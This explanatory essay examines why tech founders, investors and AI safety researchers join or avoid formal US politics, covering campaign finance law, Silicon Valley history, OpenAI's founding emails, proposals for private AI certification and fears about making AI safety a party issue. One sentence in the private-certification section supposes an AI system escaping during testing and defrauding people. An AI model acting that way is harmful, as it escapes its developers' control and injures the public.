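# Why technologists and entrepreneurs enter or avoid formal politics over transformative AI

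## What formal politics is, and how the technology industry came to it

Formal politics is the part of public life that produces laws and officeholders. It includes elections, parties, legislatures and public office, as well as the lobbying and consultation that shape laws and official rules. Many things with political effects fall outside it. A company that releases a new AI model may change the job market more than most laws do, but it enters formal politics only when it tries to influence the people who make the rules, or who gets to make them.

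Many people who build and finance AI expect transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are closest to building it. The people building and financing AI disagree about whether to enter formal politics. Some founders think it is more useful to build and leave Congress alone. Others spend heavily on elections or campaign for laws that would bind their own companies. Engagement means taking part in formal politics on questions of advanced AI, and disengagement means deciding to stay out, which excludes people who never considered taking part.

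### The instruments, and what US law allows

Federal law allows only citizens to vote in federal elections, which excludes many AI researchers working in the United States. Foreign citizens with green cards may still donate to campaigns, but those on temporary work visas may not, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law.

Party work ranges from knocking on doors to drafting a platform. Parties recently became more useful to the people who run them. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, as the Federal Election Commission explains in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The limits on what an individual may give to a candidate or a party stayed in place, as the law firm Covington noted in *Supreme Court Decision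 in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

Those ceilings are low by the standards of the technology industry. An individual may give $3,500 per candidate per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately, and $44,300 a year to a national party committee, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A corporation may not give to candidates from its own treasury, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary contributions from its managers and shareholders and passes them on to candidates.

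A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Individuals and corporations can fund one, but the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC* lists foreign nationals and federal contractors among the prohibited donors. An AI company that itself holds a federal contract therefore cannot donate, though its founder can donate personally.

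Advocacy nonprofits offer another route, and what they may do depends on their tax status. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do a limited amount of lobbying but may not campaign for or against candidates. Social welfare groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as that is not their primary activity (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They usually don't have to name their donors publicly.

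Lobbying has no spending cap either. The law mainly requires disclosure. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact with officials for it, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for it on lobbying over any three-month period. A company with in-house lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. So a founder who flies to Washington twice a year to see senators is probably not legally a lobbyist, even if the visits influence policy.

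Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of lobbying filings each year. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (GAO, 2026) estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports, but that about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government jobs. The audit does not search for people who should have registered but never did, so published lobbying totals are closer to a minimum than a full count.

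Testimony that Congress compels requires no lobbying registration, because the Clerk of the House excludes communications under subpoena from the definition of a lobbying contact. Most witnesses testify by invitation, and an academic with no client and no lobbying budget can get as much time to speak as a chief executive. Anyone may also file comments on a proposed federal regulation.

Technologists can enter government by appointment, and the lightest form is the special government employee, who may serve no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay, according to the Federal Labor Relations Authority's reprint *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*. Such an appointee can keep a business but needs a waiver to act on matters that affect it. To grant a waiver to someone who is not on an advisory committee, the supervising official must find that the financial interest is too small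 to compromise the person's work, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. In 2025, David Sacks, the investor who became the White House's AI and crypto adviser, had a waiver, while NBC Los Angeles' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk* reported no evidence that Musk had one.

Elected office is the most demanding form of formal politics. Candidates may spend unlimited amounts of their own money on their campaigns, so a rich founder faces few legal obstacles. The Constitution, however, bars naturalized citizens from the presidency, which rules out several of the industry's best-known figures.

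### Who takes part

Founders control companies and often large fortunes, and their reputations help them reach policymakers. Investors, especially venture capital firms, hold stakes in many companies and so tend to care about the rules for a whole sector. Company policy staff do the daily work of meeting congressional aides, drafting amendments and answering consultations. Employed researchers know the systems best, but they depend on an employer for salary, shares and access to computing power, which can make it risky to contradict the company in public.

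Academics are freer to speak, though some rely on industry for funding or computing power, and few have anyone to follow a bill through committee. Safety advocates work mostly at nonprofits that aim to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and those at charities may not campaign for or against candidates. People often move between these roles. A researcher may leave a laboratory, found a nonprofit, and become a government adviser two years later.

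### Exit, voice and loyalty

Scholars most often describe this choice in terms taken from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman 1970) distinguishes two responses to an institution that is getting worse. People can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and try to change it through complaint, argument or organized pressure, which he calls voice. Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work.

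Popular accounts often treat loyalty as a separate option alongside exit and voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* gives the example of a Republican intellectual who dislikes where his party is going. He can join the Democrats, protest in the media, or stay welcome in the party and use his influence quietly. In Hirschman's terms, the last option is still voice, backed by loyalty.

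A state legislature might consider a bill that requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety tests but is drafted so loosely that a firm could comply while testing very little. A founder who thinks the legislature incompetent can choose exit, by ignoring it and writing a better standard for the company's own use, or even by moving operations to another state. The founder can also use voice, by sending policy staff with amendments or paying for advertisements against the sponsor. An employee of the same company who wants a stronger bill has reason to be unhappy with both the legislature and her employer. She can resign, argue inside the firm, or sign a public letter that her managers will dislike, though loyalty to colleagues may keep her to the quieter options. An academic asked to testify can decline and go back to research without hurting his career, or he can accept, give up several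 weeks, and risk looking partisan.

Hirschman observed that when the people who care most about quality leave, voice loses its best advocates, and he gave public schools and Nigeria's railways as examples. Similarly, a laboratory whose most worried researchers resign may end up with fewer people willing to object. He also held that true exit works for private goods, where those who leave can stop caring about what they left behind. This is hard to apply to AI, because if the technology is transformative, a researcher who quits still lives with the results, and a founder who ignores the legislature still operates under its laws.

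### From the communes to the lobbying office

Hirschman thought that Americans were unusually fond of exit, because emigrants had founded the country and the frontier had given their descendants another way to leave. He placed the hippies in that tradition, as people who chose "flight rather than fight," but added that they left so conspicuously that their exit came close to voice.

Fred Turner, a Stanford professor who studies the culture of Silicon Valley, connects those hippies to the technology industry. In "Don't Be Evil" (2017), an interview with the magazine *Logic*, he described two countercultures. The New Left "did politics to change politics", concentrating on institutions and not much minding hierarchy. The New Communalists turned away from both. Between 1966 and 1973 they took part in the largest wave of commune building in American history, hoping to change consciousness with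 small-scale tools. By 1973 nearly all the communes had failed. Many of their members stayed around San Francisco, needed work, and found it in the computer business growing there. Stewart Brand, who had published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for the New Communalists, called computers "the new LSD."

According to Turner, the communes had no open way to settle who got what. Without rules or formal offices, charismatic men took charge, and some communes became highly authoritarian. He sees the same mistake in companies that expect connecting people to take the place of politics. He also sees calculation in technologists' claim to live in the future, because if they can persuade Washington of it, they can argue that regulators should leave them alone. Still, he thinks the wish to save the world is mostly sincere, and that people inside the companies have trouble telling it apart from the wish to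 do well.

The British writers Barbrook and Cameron had named this outlook two decades earlier in *The Californian Ideology* (1995), defining it as a mix of cybernetics, free-market economics and counterculture libertarianism. Technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society must adapt, united these elements. If markets and networks alone decide the future, then political debate is, in their paraphrase of the ideology, "a waste of breath." Vagle's *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously* recounts that the political theorist Langdon Winner described a similar outlook in 1997, which he called cyberlibertarianism. Vagle also recalls the Technocracy Movement of the 1930s, whose engineers, by contrast, wanted to run society themselves.

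Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology contradicted the industry's history, because public money had paid for much of early computing and for the Internet, and defense contracts had supported California's high-tech firms for decades. Their essay is a polemic. In an interview published in Schneider's *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook named Marx and Engels' *The German Ideology* as its inspiration. He and Cameron drew on magazines and well-known authors and did not ask working founders what they believed. Surveys have since asked founders directly, and the results are more mixed.

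Robert Noyce, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel in 1968, saw Washington as distant and irrelevant, according to The American Prospect's opinion article *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026). Yet the Apollo program had been an indispensable early customer for the chip industry, and when Japanese competitors threatened to displace the American firms, Noyce sought the government's help. He had helped found the industry's trade association in 1977, and in 1988 he became head of Sematech, a research consortium that got half its funding from the Defense Department.

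Software companies repeated the pattern. Microsoft kept only a token presence in Washington until the 1990s, and built a large operation there around the time the Justice Department sued it for monopolization in 1998. Some in the industry still favored exit. In the 2000s the investor Peter Thiel funded the Seasteading Institute, which planned floating cities outside any state's control. The American Prospect lists the project among several such ventures that collapsed or never started.

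The technology industry's first major show of strength in Congress was the 2012 fight over online piracy. The Stop Online Piracy Act in the House and the PROTECT IP Act in the Senate would have let the Justice Department seek court orders requiring search engines and payment services to cut off foreign sites accused of piracy. Film and record companies, which had far more experience in Washington than technology companies did, backed the bills. On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia closed for a day in protest, Google covered its logo with a black bar, and millions of people signed petitions or contacted their representatives. Congressional leaders shelved both bills within two days. Most of the technology companies' influence in the fight came from their users.

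Afterwards, the companies lobbied directly rather than relying on users. Google, which had opened a Washington office in 2005, reported about $18 million in federal lobbying in 2012. Facebook's reported spending rose from about $200,000 in 2009 to about $20 million in 2021, by which time it was among the largest corporate lobbyists in the country. Much of this lobbying was defensive, since both companies faced investigations into competition and privacy. By 2022 the largest technology firms were experienced in formal politics, regardless of what their founders said about government, but the AI laboratories and their researchers mostly were not.

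### Why AI raised the stakes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months legislators in many countries were drafting rules for AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic added to the pressure in May 2023 by signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier software companies had asked Washington to leave them alone because their products were harmless, an argument that is harder for AI companies to make after their leaders' public warnings.

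AI also depends on governments because frontier models need data centers, which need land, electricity and permits. According to an article in The American Prospect, residents and local governments blocked or delayed at least 75 planned data centers, together worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, which matches the figure for all of 2025. The article also argues that enormous capital costs push frontier AI toward a few dominant firms, and that such industries, including railroads and aerospace, have always become entangled with the state.

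The federal government has meanwhile begun to decide which models reach the market. The American Prospect reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, on contested legal authority, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models worldwide three days after launch. The models were unavailable for 18 days. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols for current and future models, but it reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

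## The case for building instead of legislating

The case for building is that legislators can restrict, tax or fund a technology, but engineers have to invent it first, and in doing so they make early choices about what it does and who gets it. Anthropic, for example, had already built and released its models when the Commerce Department made it withdraw them in June 2026. On this view, people who can build important technology should spend their working lives doing so and leave lawmaking to others.

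The argument draws on five premises that people often conflate: technology changes society faster than law does; politics is slow and mostly zero-sum; officials lack the knowledge to write good rules; whoever builds first sets the norms that others follow; and a founder's time is worth more in the company than in politics. Few of the best-known advocates of building hold all five, and several also wanted laws.

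### Escape from politics

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and later funded seasteading, argued for building instead of legislating in a Cato Unbound essay, *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009). As a Stanford student in the late 1980s, he had started a newspaper to challenge campus opinion. It helped undo the university's speech codes, but he compared the effort to trench warfare, with heavy losses and no movement in the center of the debate. The bailouts during the financial crisis then convinced him that educating voters was hopeless. He no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible, and he urged libertarians to find "an escape from politics in all its forms."

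Thiel proposed escaping to the Internet, outer space or the open ocean. He admitted that online worlds might offer only an imaginary escape, and that rockets had improved little since the 1960s. He also warned against assuming that technology would bring freedom on its own. He wrote that politics and technology were in a "deadly race", and that the outcome was undecided. He chose technology because he thought one person who built the right machinery might decide the fate of the world, while one voter almost never decides an election. In a note added after readers objected to the essay, he complained that politics makes people angry, destroys relationships and interferes with other people's lives without their consent.

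Thiel argues that politics fails mostly by pointing to libertarians' losses. He conceded that capitalism "is not that popular with the crowd", and he said libertarians struggle to win over welfare recipients and women. He later added that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone. His experience is a poor guide for people whose aims most voters share. He also took part in politics himself. By early 2017 he was the linchpin of Donald Trump's limited support in Silicon Valley, as Shen reported in *Peter Thiel Is Not Running for Governor of California* (2017).

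*Why tech leaders don't understand power, politics, and government*, published in the newsletter Modern Power by writers from the technology industry, offers a different account of why politics looks zero-sum. It attributes this to ineffective government. When nobody expects the state to deliver anything new, each faction has good reason to use it for its own interests. More housing and energy would leave most people better off, but many places have laws against building them, which a startup can't repeal.

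Balaji Srinivasan, then at the genomics startup Counsyl, took the case for exit further in a 2013 talk to young founders at Startup School, run by the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He borrowed Hirschman's choice between exit and voice, according to Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*. His model was Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could never have reformed Microsoft by joining its 26,000 employees. They started a rival instead, and Microsoft ended up imitating it. Srinivasan wanted technologists to do the same to governments by building societies that people could choose to join. He thought people could exit by degrees, from spending more of their lives online to moving abroad.

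Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice by removing the people who complain best, but Srinivasan argued that it strengthens voice because those in charge listen more when people are leaving. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the departures harm those in charge. Microsoft lost business to Google, but a legislature loses almost nothing when a founder stops answering its consultations. A founder who moves a company and its taxes to another state has more effect, though few people can do this, and it gives no protection from a dangerous model built elsewhere.

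Srinivasan's predictions test the premise that technology outruns law. He expected 3D printing to make bans on physical goods unworkable and Bitcoin to defeat controls on the movement of money. More than a decade later, regulators still decide which medical devices may go on sale, and prosecutors still seize Bitcoin. Technology changed faster than the statutes in those years, but governments kept the power to decide how far it spread. Legislatures often take years over a bill, but agencies can act quickly. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within three days of the launch.

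### Building first to set the norms

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about artificial intelligence. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and had concluded "almost definitely not." He wrote that it would therefore be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a nonprofit, with startup-like pay for the researchers. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it. OpenAI, which Altman and Musk helped found that December, grew out of this proposal.

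In the same email, Altman promised that the project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. A month later he suggested delaying a planned public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would then support it. This is a subtler case for building first, since a founder with a working laboratory has more standing to say what the rules should be.

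In the June email, Altman also proposed a five-person leadership group that included himself and Musk, The Decoder reported. The group would have set the norms, deciding how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious, with no role for voters or legislators.

In September 2017, during negotiations over a new company structure, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They warned Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied the same day that he would stop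 funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a nonprofit.

The founders' private agreement on norms was in trouble within two years. Musk had tried to set norms by building, but he later sued, asking a court to enforce them. His lawyers cited the 2015 email as evidence that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement.

Another weakness of Altman's reasoning is that every rival can use it. If AI is coming anyway and the current leader cannot be trusted, each worried founder has a reason to start another laboratory. Musk later founded xAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

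The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a clear recent expression of the builder's view. The company's only goal and only product is a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Its founders described safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, and planned to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They would sell nothing in the meantime, so that commercial pressure could not distort the research and they could "scale in peace." The statement does not mention law or government. The company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might have been close to showing its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

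Sutskever has never rejected rules. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a transcript from when he was still at OpenAI, records him discussing an international organization that would set standards for extremely capable systems. He has since become less confident in building out of public view. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether his company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "maybe." He saw an advantage in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, but he had come to think that people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that a working system persuades them far more than an essay does. He expected the public and governments to want to do something about powerful AI once they saw it.

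In that interview Sutskever also undercut the idea that the first builder sets the norms. He expected several companies to reach superintelligence at roughly the same time, because whenever one makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar. He said a cap on the power of the strongest systems, or "some kind of agreement", would help, but he did not know how to bring it about. No laboratory can establish such a cap just by building, because it works only if rivals accept it too.

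OpenAI's leaders have since reached a similar position. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. Builders would still write the norms, but they would negotiate them together. Such a deal would need a way to deal with laboratories that refuse to sign or that cheat, and companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises.

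### Altman and the governorship

Altman once weighed building against running for office himself. Nusca's *Sam Altman Is Not Running for Governor of California* (2017) recounts a May 2017 newspaper column in which Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that Altman was considering a run for governor the following year. Altman had asked him for advice, and Brown warned that millionaires who finance their own campaigns usually lose. By July Altman had no plans to run. Instead, he wanted to recruit candidates for Congress and statewide office who shared his concerns about automation and housing costs, and to put an affordable-housing measure on the ballot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley venture capitalist Sam Altman says he wants to recruit candidates* (2017).

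Altman had trouble finding anyone in his own industry to run for office. Over dinner he told technology leaders that they would be good at the job and seemed bored in their current ones, Business Insider reported, but none accepted. They had successful companies to run and wanted to stay as far from politics as they could. In October Altman said on stage that he was neither running nor considering it, because AI kept him too busy, but he thought California would benefit if someone from the industry ran in an unconventional way, Nusca reported. By the end of the year he had met with Trump voters and worked on an ethics pledge for the industry, according to Axios' *Sam Altman grapples with tech's political moment* (2017).

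Altman later explained that he thought California's housing costs were making economic justice unattainable, and that a governor who owed nothing to interest groups could try a few bold remedies. But he doubted he had the experience for the thousands of other things a governor must deal with. A bigger reason was that he considered getting AI built well the most important problem in the world, and he was not willing to set it aside.

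Altman's reasoning is the best form of the argument that a founder's time is better spent building, because he compared a specific office with a specific alternative and took his own inexperience into account. It shows why he should not have been governor, but not that he should have stayed out of politics. Governing California is a full-time job, while a founder can call a legislator in an afternoon or pay other people to follow a bill. The value of a founder's time is therefore a reason to hire good policy staff.

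Modern Power suggests that many founders may never compare building with legislating. Venture capitalists give a startup money and a target, drop it if it misses, and repeat the process until about 95 percent have failed. The founders who survive have learned to ignore anything slow, bureaucratic or political. After ten years of learning to think this way, a founder may sincerely believe that a new company is the only way to solve a public problem.

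### Private rules for frontier AI

The premise that officials know too little to regulate AI has led to a detailed proposal for doing without a central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and other institutes, wants competing private bodies to set the standards, with the government supervising them. He accepts that frontier AI creates serious risks, and that police and prosecutors could not keep up if criminals used AI to commit thousands of frauds a day.

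Ball's argument against a central regulator starts from public choice economics, which treats officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. Regulated companies know more about their products than the regulator does, so rules tend to favor them even without corruption. Ball also worries about the professions that AI threatens, including law, medicine, finance and education. A single agency would give them one place to press for rules that slow AI, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks these conflicts are political and that elected legislators should settle them in the open.

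He adds three practical objections. First, agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and supervising AI will probably require AI. Second, Congress often fails to fund the agencies it creates. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but outdated computer systems and too little money. Third, companies need to share sensitive safety information, but sharing it directly could bring antitrust trouble, and they may fear that a government agency would use it against them.

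Ball is more cautious than many others who cite officials' ignorance. He notes that by most accounts the American and British AI safety institutes hired capable experts, so he does not list recruitment among the problems specific to government. He also acknowledges that even researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work. A private certifier would therefore lack much of the same knowledge as a public one, though it might have better tools and hire faster.

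Under Ball's scheme, a legislature would create a commission of officials and outside experts with the power to license private certifiers. Each certifier would have to be technically and legally competent and independent of the industry. It would publish safety and security standards, and AI companies could choose whether to seek certification. Certifiers would audit their clients every year, and the commission would periodically audit the certifiers and renew or revoke their licenses. Ball wants several certifiers so that they compete on cost and method, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

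Companies would join to gain protection from tort claims, the lawsuits people bring over wrongful injury or damage to their property. Certified developers would be immune from such claims when users cause harm by misusing their models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the company. A company would lose its immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity would not cover harm from the company's own use of a model, such as a system that escaped during testing and began defrauding people, and consumer protection and civil rights statutes would still apply. Ball would also accept a weaker version, in which immunity stops above a set level of damage, such as $500 million.

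Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he thinks holding AI developers responsible for every misuse of intelligence would be just as unreasonable. He also cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims. The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI developer, unlike a telephone company, trains its product to give advice and can often make it refuse a dangerous request. Ball lists such safeguards among those that only developers can provide.

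Competition among certifiers could also reward leniency. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's license, all of that certifier's clients lose their immunity, so that careful companies avoid lax certifiers. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use because there are only a handful of frontier companies. If most of them chose the same certifier, punishing one failure would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits. Certifiers would also recruit from the companies they audit, so Ball suggests divestment rules and a cap on the share of staff with industry experience.

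The scheme, the most developed alternative to a government regulator, relies on private organizations, but it also needs a statute. Any group can publish safety standards and audit companies that agree to it, but it cannot stop an injured third party from suing or give a commission the power to license its competitors. A state legislature could adopt the plan because tort law is mostly state law, but Ball would prefer Congress, so that companies have the same immunity in every state. Either way, someone would first have to draft the bill, win votes for it and defend it against opponents such as trial lawyers.

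### What builders need from the state

Modern Power observes that every technology platform runs on "the ultimate platform of the state." Thiel's hopes for outer space are an example. Rockets have become much cheaper since 2009, mainly because of SpaceX, which Musk founded, but NASA contracts sustained the company in its early years.

AI companies depend on public decisions even more. Safe Superintelligence gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and the federal government decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Ball recounts that by January 2025 the controls had grown into a worldwide framework. The next administration scrapped it within months, so an election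 changed where companies could plan to put their computers.

AI companies' need for energy and land also involves them in state and local politics. Steve Hilton, the Republican nominee for governor of California in 2026, argued that the state must ease opposition to data centers to compete with Texas and Ohio (McCormick, *Steve Hilton Blames Sam Altman and Dario Amodei*). He also accused Altman and Amodei, who heads Anthropic, of damaging public trust in their industry. Hilton was campaigning partly on what AI companies need, nine years after Altman decided he was too busy with AI to run for the same office.

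A builder can fairly reply that depending on the state does not oblige anyone to help run it. Most businesses rely on roads and courts without sending their founders to the legislature, and a small laboratory can leave the lobbying on chip exports and power lines to larger companies. That works as long as the larger companies want the same rules. They may want opposite rules on safety testing or liability, and a small laboratory that stays out of politics then leaves the lobbying on those issues to its competitors.

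## The case for keeping AI safety out of party politics

Founders who avoid politics mostly fear wasting their time. Many AI safety researchers also stayed out, but because they feared harming their cause. Most expected to need governments eventually, to impose limits that no laboratory could impose on its rivals. They worried that taking a side in party politics would distort their thinking, make the other side distrust them, and give that side a reason to block safety laws.

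Much of this debate took place in two overlapping communities that many safety researchers came from. Rationalists, whose community centers on the website LessWrong, study how to reason more accurately. Effective altruists try to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Both communities took the dangers of advanced AI seriously years before most politicians did.

### Politics and clear thinking

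The best-known text in the debate is *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who later founded LessWrong. He argued that people evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political dispute could get them killed, and that they still argue about the minimum wage as if their lives depended on it. Once they have picked a side, they feel they must support all its arguments and attack all the other side's, because conceding a point feels like betraying their own side. Even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can stop doing so when an issue has a party position.

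Yudkowsky's main example was a puzzle about Richard Nixon that AI researchers often used when studying how a program should reason from rules with exceptions. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, what should the program conclude about Nixon, who was both? Yudkowsky thought the puzzle distracted readers from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

In "Politics Is the Mind-Killer," Eliezer Yudkowsky advised people making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics if they can, and to use a historical example such as Louis XVI if the point is itself political. He called politics an important subject for individuals to think about rationally, but a terrible one for learning how, and he declined to tell readers to be apolitical. The essay reports no experiments, and its evolutionary explanation for why people reason badly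 about politics is speculative. Even so, many readers came to quote the title as a reason to avoid politics altogether. Yudkowsky himself did not avoid it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, has since moved into policy work.

LessWrong discourages political discussion without banning it. *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (2021) asks people to read a series of essays before discussing politics, and to be especially careful and charitable when they do. Moderators keep posts about current news off the front page, so mostly longtime readers see them. The site encourages newcomers who arrive to argue about a recent controversy to start with other topics. These rules may keep a website pleasant and thoughtful, but they offer little help to someone who has to work with a party or a campaign.

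### Credibility with both parties

Another worry is that experts lose credibility when they seem to belong to a party. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are right, people would start to wonder how serious the threat is.

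The essay holds that a movement that wants governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties cannot stay out of politics. It distinguishes the "load-bearing" politics the cause requires, such as licensing, liability and export controls, from "hobby" politics, which covers everything else, such as a safety researcher's opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East. It argues that hobby politics does nothing for AI safety and drives away people who might otherwise have listened, and that one member's posts harm the whole movement.

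The essay proposes three rules. Safety organizations should take no official position on unrelated issues and should endorse candidates only over AI safety, if at all. The more public a person's safety role, the more they should keep their other causes private. The movement should cultivate champions in both parties.

The distinction is useful but hard to draw. The essay lists immigration as a hobby, yet visa rules affect which researchers can work in American laboratories. A campaign over data centers soon becomes one over electricity prices and land. One reader replied to the essay that many people in AI safety see their various causes as one problem, such as a general failure to coordinate. Another cited Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about all sorts of subjects without making anyone doubt that he cares about climate change. The essay's author answered that every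 unrelated opinion still pushes some potential allies away.

Effective altruists have a further problem because they lean heavily to one side politically. Only about 3 percent identified as right-wing, according to *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Not mentioning parties can keep the movement from offending Republicans, but a Republican staffer who looks into the movement will still discover the imbalance.

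### How an issue gets a party label

The most serious fear is that one party adopts AI safety and the other then blocks it. According to the 2022 post, one party can rarely pass controversial laws alone. Between 2000 and 2022, Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House together for only four years. They had 60 Senate votes in only one of those years. Without 60 votes, a majority cannot overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority stop most bills. Even if a party passes a law, its opponents may repeal it after the next election.

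The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how an issue can reach this point in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. For long periods, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles most issues as technical matters, and policy changes in small steps. Then a disaster or scandal, a new moral framing in the press, or a social movement brings an issue to a wider public. Party leaders take positions on it, and policy can change suddenly, in either direction.

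Gun control followed this course. Officials and experts had mostly treated it as a way to prevent crime. In 1977, members of the National Rifle Association revolted at its convention in Cincinnati and shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun control became part of party identity, and states later passed much stronger laws in both directions, some expanding background checks and others allowing people to carry guns without a permit.

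*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change to explain how an issue becomes tied to one party. Climate campaigners began with a universal message about protecting the planet for future generations. But carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and large sums presenting climate change as a left-wing cause. The left also already liked the proposed remedies, regulation and international coordination. Activists then took up many other left-wing causes, and Republicans who might have been persuaded concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

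The activists controlled only the last of these steps, and the essay does not show how much it mattered. If an industry's money and the nature of the remedies are enough to polarize an issue, activists cannot prevent it by staying silent about unrelated causes. The outcome also varies by country. A reader objected that in Britain, about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, favor climate action. Not every environmental problem ends in a party fight, either. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer after scientists produced clear evidence of damage, and the chemical industry helped work out the solution.

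Like climate change, AI safety could come to be seen as a left-wing cause, because safety rules would restrict rich companies and regulating technology companies sounds left-wing to many Americans. But competition with China appeals strongly to the right, and it can be used to argue for either tighter controls on chip exports or fewer rules at home. The industry also has not clearly tried to make safety a left-wing cause. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light regulation, opposed the New York state legislator Alex Bores when he ran for Congress in 2026. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores* (2026), a post by one of his supporters, the network's advertisements avoided mentioning his support for AI safety because its own position was so unpopular.

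For people who want to influence policy without joining a side, the 2022 post recommends the economist Robin Hanson's advice to "pull policy ropes sideways." Most political fights concern a few familiar questions, such as the overall level of taxes. Hanson cited research by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showing that one dimension explains 85 percent of the variation in congressional votes. A proposal outside that dimension may meet little resistance because neither party has a reason to fight it. This approach suited AI safety in 2022, when almost no voter named technology as a top concern, but it is harder to follow once candidates are campaigning on AI.

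### Carrick Flynn's run for Congress

In 2022, Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. He had worked on AI policy at two research centers, but his platform emphasized pandemic preparedness and economic growth. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) called him effective altruism's first political candidate.

Most of the money behind Carrick Flynn came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made his fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on Flynn, a record for a single PAC in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). Another super PAC, whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Voters learned only after the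 primary that Protect Our Future had supplied that money too.

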